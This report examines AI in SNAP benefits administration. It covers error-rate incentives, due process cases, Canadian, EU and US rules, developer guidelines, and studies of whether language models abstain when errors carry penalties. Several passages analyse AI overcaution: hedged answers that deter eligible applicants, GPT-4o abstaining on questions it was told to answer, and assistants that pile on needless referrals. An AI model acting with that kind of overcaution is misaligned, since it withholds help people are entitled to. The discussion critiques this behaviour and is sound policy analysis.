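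The national SNAP payment error rate was 10.62 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, and Blake cites a Brookings estimate that 35 states could have to contribute. *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026) reports that nine states have rates low enough to exempt them. Michigan could owe $300 million. *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026) reports that the state's rate still rose from 9.53 to 9.89 percent in a year.

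To calculate the error rate, reviewers check a sample of households that receive SNAP each month and add the overpayments to the underpayments. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, gives the example of a state that issues $10 million in a month, including $200,000 to ineligible households and $300,000 in excess payments to eligible ones. It also underpays other households by $100,000. Its error rate is 6 percent, because the underpayments don't offset the overpayments. But if the state wrongly refuses a household altogether, the rate doesn't change.

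Suppose a caseworker thinks an applicant has an 80 percent chance of qualifying for the average benefit of $187 a month. Granting it adds an expected $37 a month to the state's errors, and refusing it adds nothing. Using this error rate amounts to setting R, the harm of a wrongful refusal, at zero. A state that cared only about its error rate would refuse every applicant it had any doubt about.

The rate can even count a correct payment as an error. According to CBPP's *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*, reviewers since 2022 have counted the entire benefit as an overpayment after certain procedural errors, even if the household was eligible and got the right amount. Paying a family exactly the $187 it is due can therefore add $187 to the errors, while wrongly giving it nothing would add none.

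States have some reason to pay eligible people in full, because the law entitles eligible households to SNAP and underpayments count toward a state's error rate. But overpayments made up 9.26 points of the 10.93 percent national rate in 2024, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *SNAP*, so a state that wants to lower its rate quickly will look for those first. An odd exception in the law lets states with particularly high error rates delay the new costs for up to two years, according to CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, so a state just below the cut-off could gain for a while by making more mistakes.

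### Are 44 percent of SNAP denials wrong?

States measure wrongful refusals separately through the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), which they calculate from a monthly sample of households whose benefits they have denied, ended or suspended. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a study of unemployment insurance in Colorado, states in its introduction that 44 percent of SNAP denials are incorrect, but the Food and Nutrition Service page on CAPER that it cites doesn't support the claim.

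The page gives a national CAPER of 44 percent for 2022 and 44.5 percent for 2023, but these figures count a case if the state made any mistake in the decision, the notice, the procedure or the timing. A state that correctly refuses an ineligible household and sends an unclear letter has made an error under CAPER. The components for 2023 overlap, because one case can have several faults:

| What reviewers found | Share |
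|---|---|
| Any fault | 44.5% |
| Inaccurate decision | 17% |
| Inaccurate notice | 18% |
| Notice not specific, clear or understandable | 15% |
| Late action | 13% |
| No notice sent | 7% |

The decision was therefore wrong in about one case in six. That figure includes ended and suspended benefits, so the rate for new applications alone may be different. This still affects a lot of households, and the faulty notices make it harder for them to understand and challenge the decision. The overall CAPER was 23 percent in 2016. Its rise since then shows that states have become worse at handling refusals, but not necessarily that they refuse more eligible people.

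### What states use AI to flag

States are now buying software to lower the payment error rate. Michigan uses its MiCARA tool to review more cases, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Nevada spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS that scores potential errors by risk, so caseworkers can check the most likely ones first. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same technology, and Florida's lawmakers have approved $4 million for machine learning. New York City uses AI to look for mismatched calculations before anyone processes a case, according to ArcaMax. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) called the systems untested, and advocates told Axios they saw little evidence of safeguards.

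States and suppliers have mostly reported their results as sums of money. SAS says its system helped Nevada find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months. Nevada says no one has wrongly lost benefits or waited longer as a result. That is encouraging, but the claim comes from the agency that bought the system. Software that checks cases before approval, or households already receiving benefits, can detect that a family gets too little, but it won't find a family that the state has already turned away. A state could run the same checks on refusals before sending them, and might find, for instance, that a "missing" payslip was already in the file.

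More precise flags would also help. *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026), an analysis of public data on payment errors, found that models predict errors much better when they include a household's benefit as a share of the maximum. It warns that incorrect or imprecise targeting could reduce access and increase hunger. When a flag identifies one doubtful figure, a caseworker can ask about that figure instead of asking for everything, as she might if the flag only marked the family as high-risk.

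Each additional request causes some eligible families to lose their benefit. If 97 percent of them complete each step, 89 percent remain after four steps and 86 percent after five. Guidehouse, a consultancy, describes an "accuracy trap" in which agencies add checks to reduce errors, and more households miss a step, lose their benefits and then reapply. The extra work leaves staff less time to get cases right. Guidehouse sells advice on this problem, but the mechanism is plausible.

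### Hedging can turn people away

An assistant that answers the public can deter eligible people without refusing anybody. A mother who has just lost some of her shifts might ask whether she can get SNAP. A hedged answer would be:

> Eligibility depends on many factors, including income, household size and expenses. Please contact your local office for more information.

Every word is true, but she may conclude that she probably doesn't qualify. The GOV.UK Chat team saw users leave when they got no answer, and this reply isn't much better. If the assistant has her income and household size, it could say:

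> You probably qualify. I don't know your rent or childcare costs, which could change the amount. Applying is free, and the office will decide.

This reply doesn't grant her anything, so the threshold for granting a benefit doesn't apply. If she applies and doesn't qualify, she and the office waste some time. Suppose that time is worth $150 in total, and that an eligible family that doesn't apply loses $187 a month for a year, or $2,244. The assistant should then encourage her to apply if she has more than about a 7 percent chance of qualifying. If her chance is 10 percent, it should tell her how to apply, but also that she probably won't get the benefit, so that she doesn't count on the money.

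The assistant should weigh the case differently if applying could harm the person. Someone worried about the effect on her immigration status, for example, needs an adviser before she fills in the form, and the assistant should help her find one.

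## What do the law and AI developers' own rules require?

A family that already receives food benefits has firmer legal rights than one that is deciding whether to apply. American courts established in the 1970s that a state can't stop the payments without a fair procedure, and that what counts as fair depends partly on how badly a mistake would hurt the family. Canada and the European Union have since written rules for automated decisions that also get stricter as the stakes rise, and AI developers have published instructions for how models should behave when an error could do serious harm. The legal rules mostly protect the claimant, while the developers' instructions focus more on the user.

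### A hearing before the money stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged the way the city had ended their welfare payments. The city let people object in writing beforehand, but they could argue their case in person only after the money had stopped. The Supreme Court ruled that this was too late, because an eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while she waits, and having to look for food leaves her less able to fight the decision. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a law review article on AI in benefits offices, quotes the Court's concern for "uninterrupted provision" of aid to those who qualify, which implies that paying the missed benefits later doesn't undo the harm.

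The Court also refused to let the caseworker present the recipient's side, because the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against the recipient. An AI summary of a claimant's letter has a similar weakness, particularly if the same assistant has drafted the case for ending her benefit, so the official should read the letter itself.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards, even though the wait could exceed a year. It weighed three factors:

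1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and how much extra safeguards would probably reduce the risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguards.

Disability benefits aren't based on financial need, so the Court assumed that George Eldridge was less likely to be destitute than a welfare recipient. His eligibility also depended mostly on doctors' reports, which the Court considered more reliable than testimony that relies on a witness's honesty.

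The three factors correspond closely to the terms of the referral formula. The private interest is the loss from an error, L. The value of a safeguard is how much it lowers the chance of error, and the burden on the government is the cost of a referral, r. A safeguard is worth having if L multiplied by the fall in the chance of error exceeds r. Judges don't usually put figures on these factors, and they also care about things the formula omits, such as whether the person got to speak.

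### Weighing one termination

Suppose an assistant treats the aunt's $200 gift as monthly income, which puts the family over the SNAP limit, and the office plans to end the family's $187 benefit. The first factor strongly favours the family, since SNAP goes to people who are short of money, as welfare did in *Goldberg*. The second also favours the family, because the termination depends on whether the aunt will send more money, and the family knows more about that than the file shows.

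The third factor depends on the safeguard. Suppose the office ends benefits for 100 families on grounds like these and 10 of the decisions are wrong. Each wrong decision does $3,000 of harm, and hearings cost $400 each and correct 70% of the wrong decisions they review. Hearings for all 100 families would cost $40,000 and prevent $21,000 of harm. If only 20 families ask for a hearing, including eight of the ten whose benefits were wrongly ended, the hearings would cost $8,000 and prevent about $16,800 of harm. A $5 phone call to every family would cost $500 in total and prevent $15,000 of harm even if it caught only half of the mistakes.

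Under federal SNAP rules, a household can request a hearing. If it asks in time, it can usually keep its benefit until the decision, but has to repay the money if it loses. Families have to know they can ask, and as the error figures for 2023 showed, states often sent a faulty notice or none.

These calculations need an error rate, which many agencies don't have. Ho and colleagues argue that *Mathews* already requires agencies to measure it, because its second factor is the "risk of erroneous deprivation", and nobody can compare that risk under a human and under an AI system without measuring both. In their view, an agency that adopts AI for benefits work without evaluating it probably violates due process. This is a scholarly argument, not a court ruling, but it is a strong one because an agency without an error rate is guessing at the second factor. Ho and colleagues also show that measurement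 is practical. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, has evaluated its telephone help lines as it added machine assistance, and the researchers audited state chatbots with a simple set of tests.

They also describe a legal rule that takes no account of stakes. Federal regulations require "merit staff" to determine eligibility. These are civil servants hired under rules meant to keep politics out of benefit decisions. Other rules set deadlines. During the pandemic, some state unemployment agencies received up to 33 times their normal number of claims. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42 percent. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants nationwide waited over a month for their money. A state in that position had to break either the staffing rule or the deadline, and the staffing rule protected few of the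 people who were waiting.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government scores each automated system before using it. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. A department answers them at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the results. The risk answers add up to at most 169 points, and the percentage of that maximum scored determines the system's level: up to 25 percent for Level I, 50 for Level II, 75 for Level III and 100 for Level IV.

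The questions ask how the decision could affect people's rights, health and economic interests, how long the effects would last and whether anyone could reverse them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* then attaches duties to each level. In its 2024 wording, the main ones were:

| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Who may make it | Expert review before launch | Approval to operate |
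|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | Software alone | None | No special approval |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | Software alone | At least one expert | No special approval |
| III | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A human makes the final decision | At least one expert | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human makes the final decision | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

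The requirements for explanations also get stricter further up the scale. At the bottom, the department only has to publish a general account of common results. At higher levels, it has to give a plain-language explanation to each client whom it denies a benefit or service. The directive doesn't give this right to people who get what they asked for, so in this respect it treats refusals as more serious than grants.

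This is the most fully developed official scheme for matching caution to stakes, and it takes reversibility and duration into account throughout. But the level depends on more than the stakes. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, more than the 52 for impact, and the type of decision carries only 8. A system with the maximum score for impact and decision type, and zero for everything else, would get 60 of 169 points, or 36 percent. That would put it at Level II, where software may refuse people without human involvement. No real system would score zero on everything else, but a simple program that makes grave decisions can score lower than a complicated one that makes milder ones.

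Two scoring rules can also lower a system's level. Departments are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, so a system can get a lower risk score because the department doesn't know whether a decision is reversible. And if a department earns at least 80 percent of the available mitigation points, its risk score is reduced by 15 percent. A system with 98 risk points is at 58 percent, which is Level III. The reduction brings it to 83.3 points, or 49 percent, which is Level II. Good mitigation may well make errors rarer, but it doesn't make a wrongful refusal less harmful, and the lower level can remove the requirement that a human make the final decision.

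The directive covers tools that only advise or summarise for officials, as well as pilots that affect real clients. It doesn't cover straightforward calculations that don't replace anyone's judgement. An agency could have tried to describe Robodebt that way, although no law prescribed averaging and the software did replace the officials who used to investigate. The Government of Canada says about 97 federal institutions have to comply, but the Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own legislation. That agency pays the Canada Child Benefit, so the directive doesn't cover one of the country's largest family payments.

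### The European rules

The EU's AI Act has fewer levels and more detail about each. It bans a few uses of AI and lists others as high-risk, including public authorities' use of AI to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible, and overseers must be able to override a system or ignore its output. The Act requires oversight to fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, so caution is supposed to vary even within the high-risk category. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system.

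However, the Act exempts an assistant in a benefits office from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. An assistant that copies figures from scanned payslips into a table would probably be exempt, but one that tells a caseworker the aunt's gift counts as income probably would not, because it influences the outcome.

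It is harder to tell whether the EU's exemption for preparatory work covers a summary of a claimant's file. The summary looks like preparation, but an omission from it can decide the case. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which EU law defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate matters such as someone's health or economic situation. Many summaries of benefit files arguably do that. The supplier makes the first judgement about whether its own product is exempt, which is awkward because an exemption means less work for the supplier. Canada's rules avoid the problem by covering such summaries outright.

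The Act's duties for benefit systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards suppliers would rely on weren't ready. The Act may therefore not yet protect claimants.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Ending a benefit clearly has a legal effect, so the stakes test is easy to meet. But an agency can put an official at the end of the process and argue that the decision is no longer "solely" automated, so the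 article doesn't apply.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A benefits assistant could fall under the same reasoning if officials nearly always follow its recommendations. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, allows more automated decisions, provided that people can contest them and have a human intervene.

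Article 22 requires safeguards for a significant decision only if no human takes part in it. This requirement doesn't depend on how likely the system is to be wrong or how much attention the official pays. The article also doesn't settle the empirical question of whether an official's involvement makes decisions more accurate.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The US government's test falls between the Canadian and European ones. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, calls an AI use high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. A use can qualify even if a human oversees it. For high-impact uses, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who operate it and offer the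 people affected a human review or appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases.

The phrase "principal basis" also leaves a gap. If an assistant recommends ending a benefit and officials usually agree, its output is clearly a principal basis for the decision. But if an assistant's summary of the file omits the one letter that would have saved the claim, the official may sincerely say that she based her decision on the whole file.

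The memorandum also binds only federal agencies. It covers the Social Security Administration, which runs federal retirement and disability benefits, but not the states and counties that run SNAP. The caseworker with the question about the aunt's gift is bound by the federal SNAP regulations, the Constitution and any rules her state has made about AI. If her state has made none, the most specific rules about the assistant's behaviour may be the ones its developer wrote.

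### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version comes close to asking for caution that scales with stakes. It tells the model to express uncertainty whenever that would or should change what the user does, and to consider both how unsure it is and what could happen if the answer is wrong. In high-stakes situations, it asks for "heightened caution and more explicit expressions of uncertainty."

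It also ranks the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, and it discourages needless hedging as well as bluffing. But a ranking doesn't determine how sure the model should be before it answers. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −2 and −5 points. With a probability p of being right, a hedged answer beats silence when

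0.8p > 2(1 − p),

which means that p is above 0.71. Dropping the hedge is worthwhile when

0.2p > 3(1 − p),

or p above 0.94. Now make both kinds of wrong answer ten times as costly. The ranking stays the same, but the two thresholds rise to 0.96 and 0.99. So a model could respect the ranking perfectly and still be just as ready to answer a question about ending a benefit as one about a street name.

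The Spec's instructions on uncertainty are "guidelines", the lowest of its five levels of authority. An organisation that builds on the model can override a guideline implicitly, through context. If a county office tells its assistant to keep every reply to one sentence, the model may reasonably drop the caveats. Overrides can also help the office. By default the model should avoid stating its uncertainty in percentages, but an office that wants calibrated figures can ask for them.

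More importantly for benefits work, the guideline describes the consequences of a wrong answer "to the user", ranging from embarrassment to serious physical harm. In the gift question, the user is the caseworker, who will probably suffer embarrassment at most. Other parts of the document are broader. One tells the model to be especially careful about facts when an error could cause real-world harm, without specifying to whom, and another tells it to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. A model that read the whole Spec carefully could infer that the family matters, but the section about uncertainty doesn't tell it to consider them.

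OpenAI has also written rules for models that take actions. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a principle, added in September 2025, that the model should prefer reversible approaches, and minimise and disclose irreversible actions. This is more useful than the advice on hedging for an assistant that can change case records. Such an assistant could, for example, draft a termination that takes effect only when the caseworker confirms it.

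OpenAI has since reorganised the Spec around five core values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, says that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the values, care, means attending to the circumstances of "those affected", and another, harm minimisation, includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A family that loses its food benefit is among those affected, so the stated values now cover people other than the user.

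That may change less in practice than it appears to. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new complaint is that in many of the added examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Benefits work has many hard cases where considerations conflict. For example, a caseworker may want a quick answer while the family needs a correct one and other families are waiting.

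### Review before high-stakes actions

The developer's contract with its customers can protect claimants more directly than its instructions to the model. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid customers to automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review." High-stakes actions include any step that materially affects someone's important interests, such as their safety, legal rights or the services they depend on, and the sensitive areas include essential government services, housing and migration. Because the policy refers to "a person's" interests, it protects claimants who have never used the tool. It also mentions submissions and other steps as well as decisions, which suggests that an assistant that files a benefit application by itself could break the rule.

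The policy applies to good and bad outcomes alike. Granting a benefit materially affects access to it, just as refusing it does, so an office that let software approve simple claims and sent every refusal to an official would seem to need human review of the approvals too. Under a strict reading, this would delay decisions for the families with the clearest cases. OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners, and an agency with a good record of accurate approvals might ask for one.

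The policy also does not define human review. An official who spends an hour with a file has reviewed the case, but one who clicks "approve" 200 times in a morning may believe that she has reviewed her cases too. A state that wanted a more thorough review would have to specify it in its own rules, for instance by requiring the official to record which document supports the decision.

### Anthropic's constitution

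Anthropic relies on fewer fixed rules and more explanation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have. When an action might do harm, Claude is supposed to consider, among other things, how likely the harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect and how vulnerable they are. This report uses the same components of stakes, plus duration.

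The constitution also says that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", and that the risk of Claude being too cautious is as real to Anthropic as the risk of it being harmful. It rejects help that hedges everything and refuses when in doubt. This is a useful corrective in a benefits office, where referring a question can seem harmless to the assistant even when a family is waiting for the answer.

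Askell and colleagues distinguish "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from people whose interests it should consider without taking orders from them. The agency and the caseworker are principals. The claimant is in the second group, so she can't tell Claude what to do, but Claude should still take harm to her into account.

The distinction also helps with deference. Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions within her purview, and if it disagrees with how she wants something done, it can say so and then do it her way. Deciding whether the gift counts as income is within the caseworker's purview. But the decision affects somebody else's food, and the constitution's respect for people's choices is easiest to justify when they bear the consequences themselves. An assistant that politely raised its doubt once and then recorded $200 a month as instructed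 would have respected the caseworker's role. It is less clear whether it would have given enough weight to the claimant's interests, and that might depend on whether anyone else was going to check the decision.

### The person outside the conversation

Instructions about harm to the user work well enough when a claimant uses a public chatbot herself, because the user is also the person at risk. In the assistant's other roles, the user and the person at risk are usually different people. For example, a caseworker may consult the assistant about a family's case, and the family learns the outcome from a letter two weeks later.

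Suppose the assistant is 90 percent sure about the gift, and a $5 phone call would settle the question. If the assistant counts only the harm to its user, the caseworker, a mistake might cost $20 in time to correct. The call is then worth making only if the assistant is less than 75 percent sure, so it skips the call. If it also counts the $3,000 of harm to the family, it should call unless it is more than 99.8 percent sure. The two calculations differ only in whose losses go into L.

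Because the claimant is absent, she also can't ask again after a vague answer or point out a mistake, as a user can. A user who finds the caveats tiresome can tell the assistant to drop them, and the claimant has no say, even though they may be there for her benefit. She can't supply missing facts either, so the assistant might never learn that the aunt's money was a loan.

Due process deals with the same problem by including the claimant. She learns from the notice what the agency thinks and why, and she can respond at the hearing. An assistant can't hold a hearing, but it can ask the caseworker whether anyone has asked the family, and it can draft a notice that names the disputed $200 so that the family knows what to contest. An agency can also mention the claimant in the assistant's instructions, starting with one sentence such as "When you judge how serious a mistake would be, count the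 harm to the claimant, who can't see this conversation."

### Fixed levels or judgement?

In Canada, officials decide how much caution is required in advance by sorting systems into levels, each with fixed duties. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model instead weighs the circumstances of each case. OpenAI's documents use some of both approaches. They include a few rules that nobody can override, a larger set of defaults that customers can change, and a usage policy that sets minimum requirements for high-stakes automation.

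Fixed levels, like fixed labels on records, can be audited and give families with similar facts the same procedure. They also prevent a supervisor under pressure to clear a backlog from arguing that this week's terminations are less serious than last week's, which might get a model to treat them with less caution.

But levels are crude. The Canadian score applies to a whole project, so an assistant that both corrects addresses and advises on terminations gets a single level. A high level burdens address corrections needlessly, while a low one gives terminations too little protection. Small differences in score can also have large effects. Near 84.5, half of the 169 points, one answer to one question may determine whether a decision can be automated or must be made by a human. A department that wants to avoid the extra work therefore has a reason to look for an answer that lowers its score.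 The agency could reduce both problems by assessing each task separately, but it would have to do many more assessments.

Judgement can respond to facts that no questionnaire foresaw, and it can let a simple case through when the general rule would delay it for no benefit. Askell and colleagues also argue that a narrow rule may teach a model a bad general lesson. They worry that a model required always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to care more about covering itself than about meeting people's needs. An assistant trained to end every answer with "contact your local office" could plausibly learn the same priority. How much training on written principles affects a model's behaviour is a separate, empirical question.

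The constitution acknowledges that relying on judgement makes behaviour less predictable. It says that clear rules make most sense when errors are serious enough for predictability and evaluability to become critical, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Terminating a family's benefit fits the first condition well, because the claimant has a right to challenge the decision and somebody must be able to say afterwards which procedure the agency should have followed. The third condition applies too, because an agency with a financial reason to refuse doubtful cases has a reason to describe them to the assistant in whatever way leads it to support a refusal. So by Anthropic's criteria, the most serious benefit decisions call for rules, while most of the work around them, such as choosing what to ask a family or how to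 word a doubt, is better left to judgement.

A rule and the assistant's own judgment can work together if the rule sets a minimum and the assistant may add to it. An office could require an official to decide every termination, however confident the assistant is, and let the assistant ask for a further check when it notices something unusual. The assistant could not waive the official's decision, so nobody would gain by persuading it that a case was minor.

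But an assistant that can only add checks will tend to add too many, because each one looks prudent by itself. The office could limit the assistant's discretionary referrals to, say, 20 a week and review each month how many changed a decision. If 19 in 20 changed nothing, the office could lower the limit or narrow the grounds for referral. If most caught a mistake, it would have reason to turn the assistant's usual grounds for concern into a rule.

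## Do today's models become more careful when errors cost more?

In their documents, OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to weigh the harm a mistake could do, but the models may not follow that instruction. Researchers have mostly tested whether they do with exam questions, because these have known answers and the prompt can state the penalty for an error. In some tests, models answered almost everything even when the penalty for an error was 100 times the reward for a right answer. In others, they declined more questions as the required confidence rose, though seldom the right number. Differences between the prompts probably explain part of the variation in results. They also make the results hard to apply to a benefits office, where nobody states a penalty.

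### How a penalty sweep works

In a penalty sweep, researchers ask a model the same questions several times and change only λ, the stated penalty for a wrong answer. Under the exam-marking rule, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ).

Suppose a well-calibrated model is 95 percent sure of its answers to 60 questions and 60 percent sure of its answers to another 40. If it answers all of them, it gets 81 right and 19 wrong.

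| Penalty (λ) | Confidence needed | Questions it should answer | Score if it does so | Score if it answers all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 62 | 62 |
| 10 | 91% | 60 | 27 | −109 |
| 100 | 99% | 0 | 0 | −1,819 |

The model's abstention rate should therefore rise from 0 to 40 to 100 percent, while its stated confidence should stay at 95 and 60 percent throughout. If a sweep finds that neither changes, the model's only failure is that it didn't abstain more often.

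### Models that kept answering

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models answered almost every question regardless of the penalty for a wrong answer, and that their average confidence hardly changed. In its test, RiskEval, each model saw the scoring rule, with penalties of up to 100, then answered or abstained and stated its confidence. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions). The test covered ten models: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini; Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3n; two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, one of which reasons at length before answering; Meta's Llama 4 Maverick; and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-Thinking.

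Wang and colleagues used two measures to compare each decision with the model's stated confidence. *Policy consistency* is the share of decisions that match the best choice for that confidence. *Regret* is the number of expected points the model loses by choosing otherwise. If a model is 50 percent sure and the penalty for a wrong answer is 10, answering earns 0.5 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 points on average. Abstaining earns zero, so the regret of answering is 4.5. Dividing by 1 + λ, where λ is the penalty, gives a normalised regret of 0.41, which is also the gap between the model's 50 percent confidence and the 91 percent at which answering breaks even.

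These are the scores for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, divided by 1 + λ and averaged over penalties of 10 or more. A model that always abstained would score zero.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Score | Score if it had acted on its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
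| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 94% | 49% | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

All ten models would have scored higher if they had acted on their stated confidence, but they would still have scored below zero because that confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 points on average.

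Regret can also mislead anyone who uses it to choose a model, because it is calculated from the model's stated confidence, even when that confidence is inaccurate. Qwen had the lowest regret of the ten models but a worse score than GPT-5-nano, which had the highest regret. GPT-5-nano's regret was high because it often answered despite stating low confidence, while Qwen stated such high confidence in its wrong answers that giving them seemed reasonable. An agency should therefore check calibration as well as regret.

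On the easy questions in GSM8K, the risk was instead too much caution. The models were right so often that deciding whether to answer rarely mattered, and GPT-5-nano was underconfident. If it had acted on its confidence, it would have withheld too many right answers, and its score averaged over all penalties would have fallen slightly, from 0.434 to 0.425.

Wang and colleagues then told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain, but this changed almost nothing. They conclude that the habit of answering is hard to override with a prompt. They may be right, but both versions of their prompt also asked for "your best answer in your own words", which could have encouraged the models to answer.

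*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports much the same result from a separate test of 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-Reasoner. The models answered questions from GSM8K, GPQA and the medical benchmark MedQA, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for each wrong answer. They typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time and got more than 10 percent of answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones would score −910, while a model that always abstained would score zero. Models trained to reason at length did no better, and some were among the least responsive to the penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues blame training that never rewards abstention over a wrong answer, and they propose changing it.

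### Models that held back

Other experiments show that models can use their confidence to decide when to abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured confidence from the probabilities a model assigned to the options, which they adjusted using a separate set of questions. They then asked the questions again, adding a fifth option to abstain and a warning to be careful.

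OpenAI's GPT-4o now abstained on 57 percent of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty did. To test whether confidence caused abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B by adding either a pattern found in its high-confidence answers or the reverse of that pattern. Gemma abstained 67 percent of the time with the strongest low-confidence change and 7 percent with the strongest high-confidence change.

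GPT-4o's caution, however, removed more right answers than errors. Without the option to abstain, it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. With the option, it got 300 right and 134 wrong. Losing 337 right answers to avoid 229 errors is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is more than about 1.5 times the credit for a right answer.

In a further experiment, the prompt stated how confident the model had to be before answering, and this threshold varied from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion all abstained more as the threshold rose. But GPT-4o was too cautious. When it was 80 percent sure and the threshold was 46 percent, it was as likely to abstain as to answer, although the instruction told it to answer.

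These results also depended on finding a prompt that worked. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5 percent of the time until the threshold reached 80 percent. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100 percent. They excluded Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it had abstained on only 4 percent of questions when first given the option. The study shows that several models can use their confidence to decide when to abstain, but not that models usually do so in response to an ordinary request.

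In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior in more recent models. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 short factual questions, with thresholds of 0, 50, 75 and 90 percent stated in the prompt. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At 75 and 90 percent, which correspond to penalties of 3 and 9, all four answered so many questions wrongly that they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

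Kalai and colleagues improved the scores of all four models by having each one answer a question twice, compare its two answers and abstain if they disagreed. An office could use the same check on a question about benefits with some extra computing, but a model that has misread the rule can give the same wrong answer twice.

### How much depends on the wording?

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the prompts gave models different information. RiskEval's prompt gave only the penalty, so a model had to work out that a penalty of 10 requires 91 percent confidence. Kumaran and colleagues stated the required confidence, as did Kalai and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small trial that described penalties for errors instead of credit for abstaining, but their sample wording for a penalty also states the required confidence.

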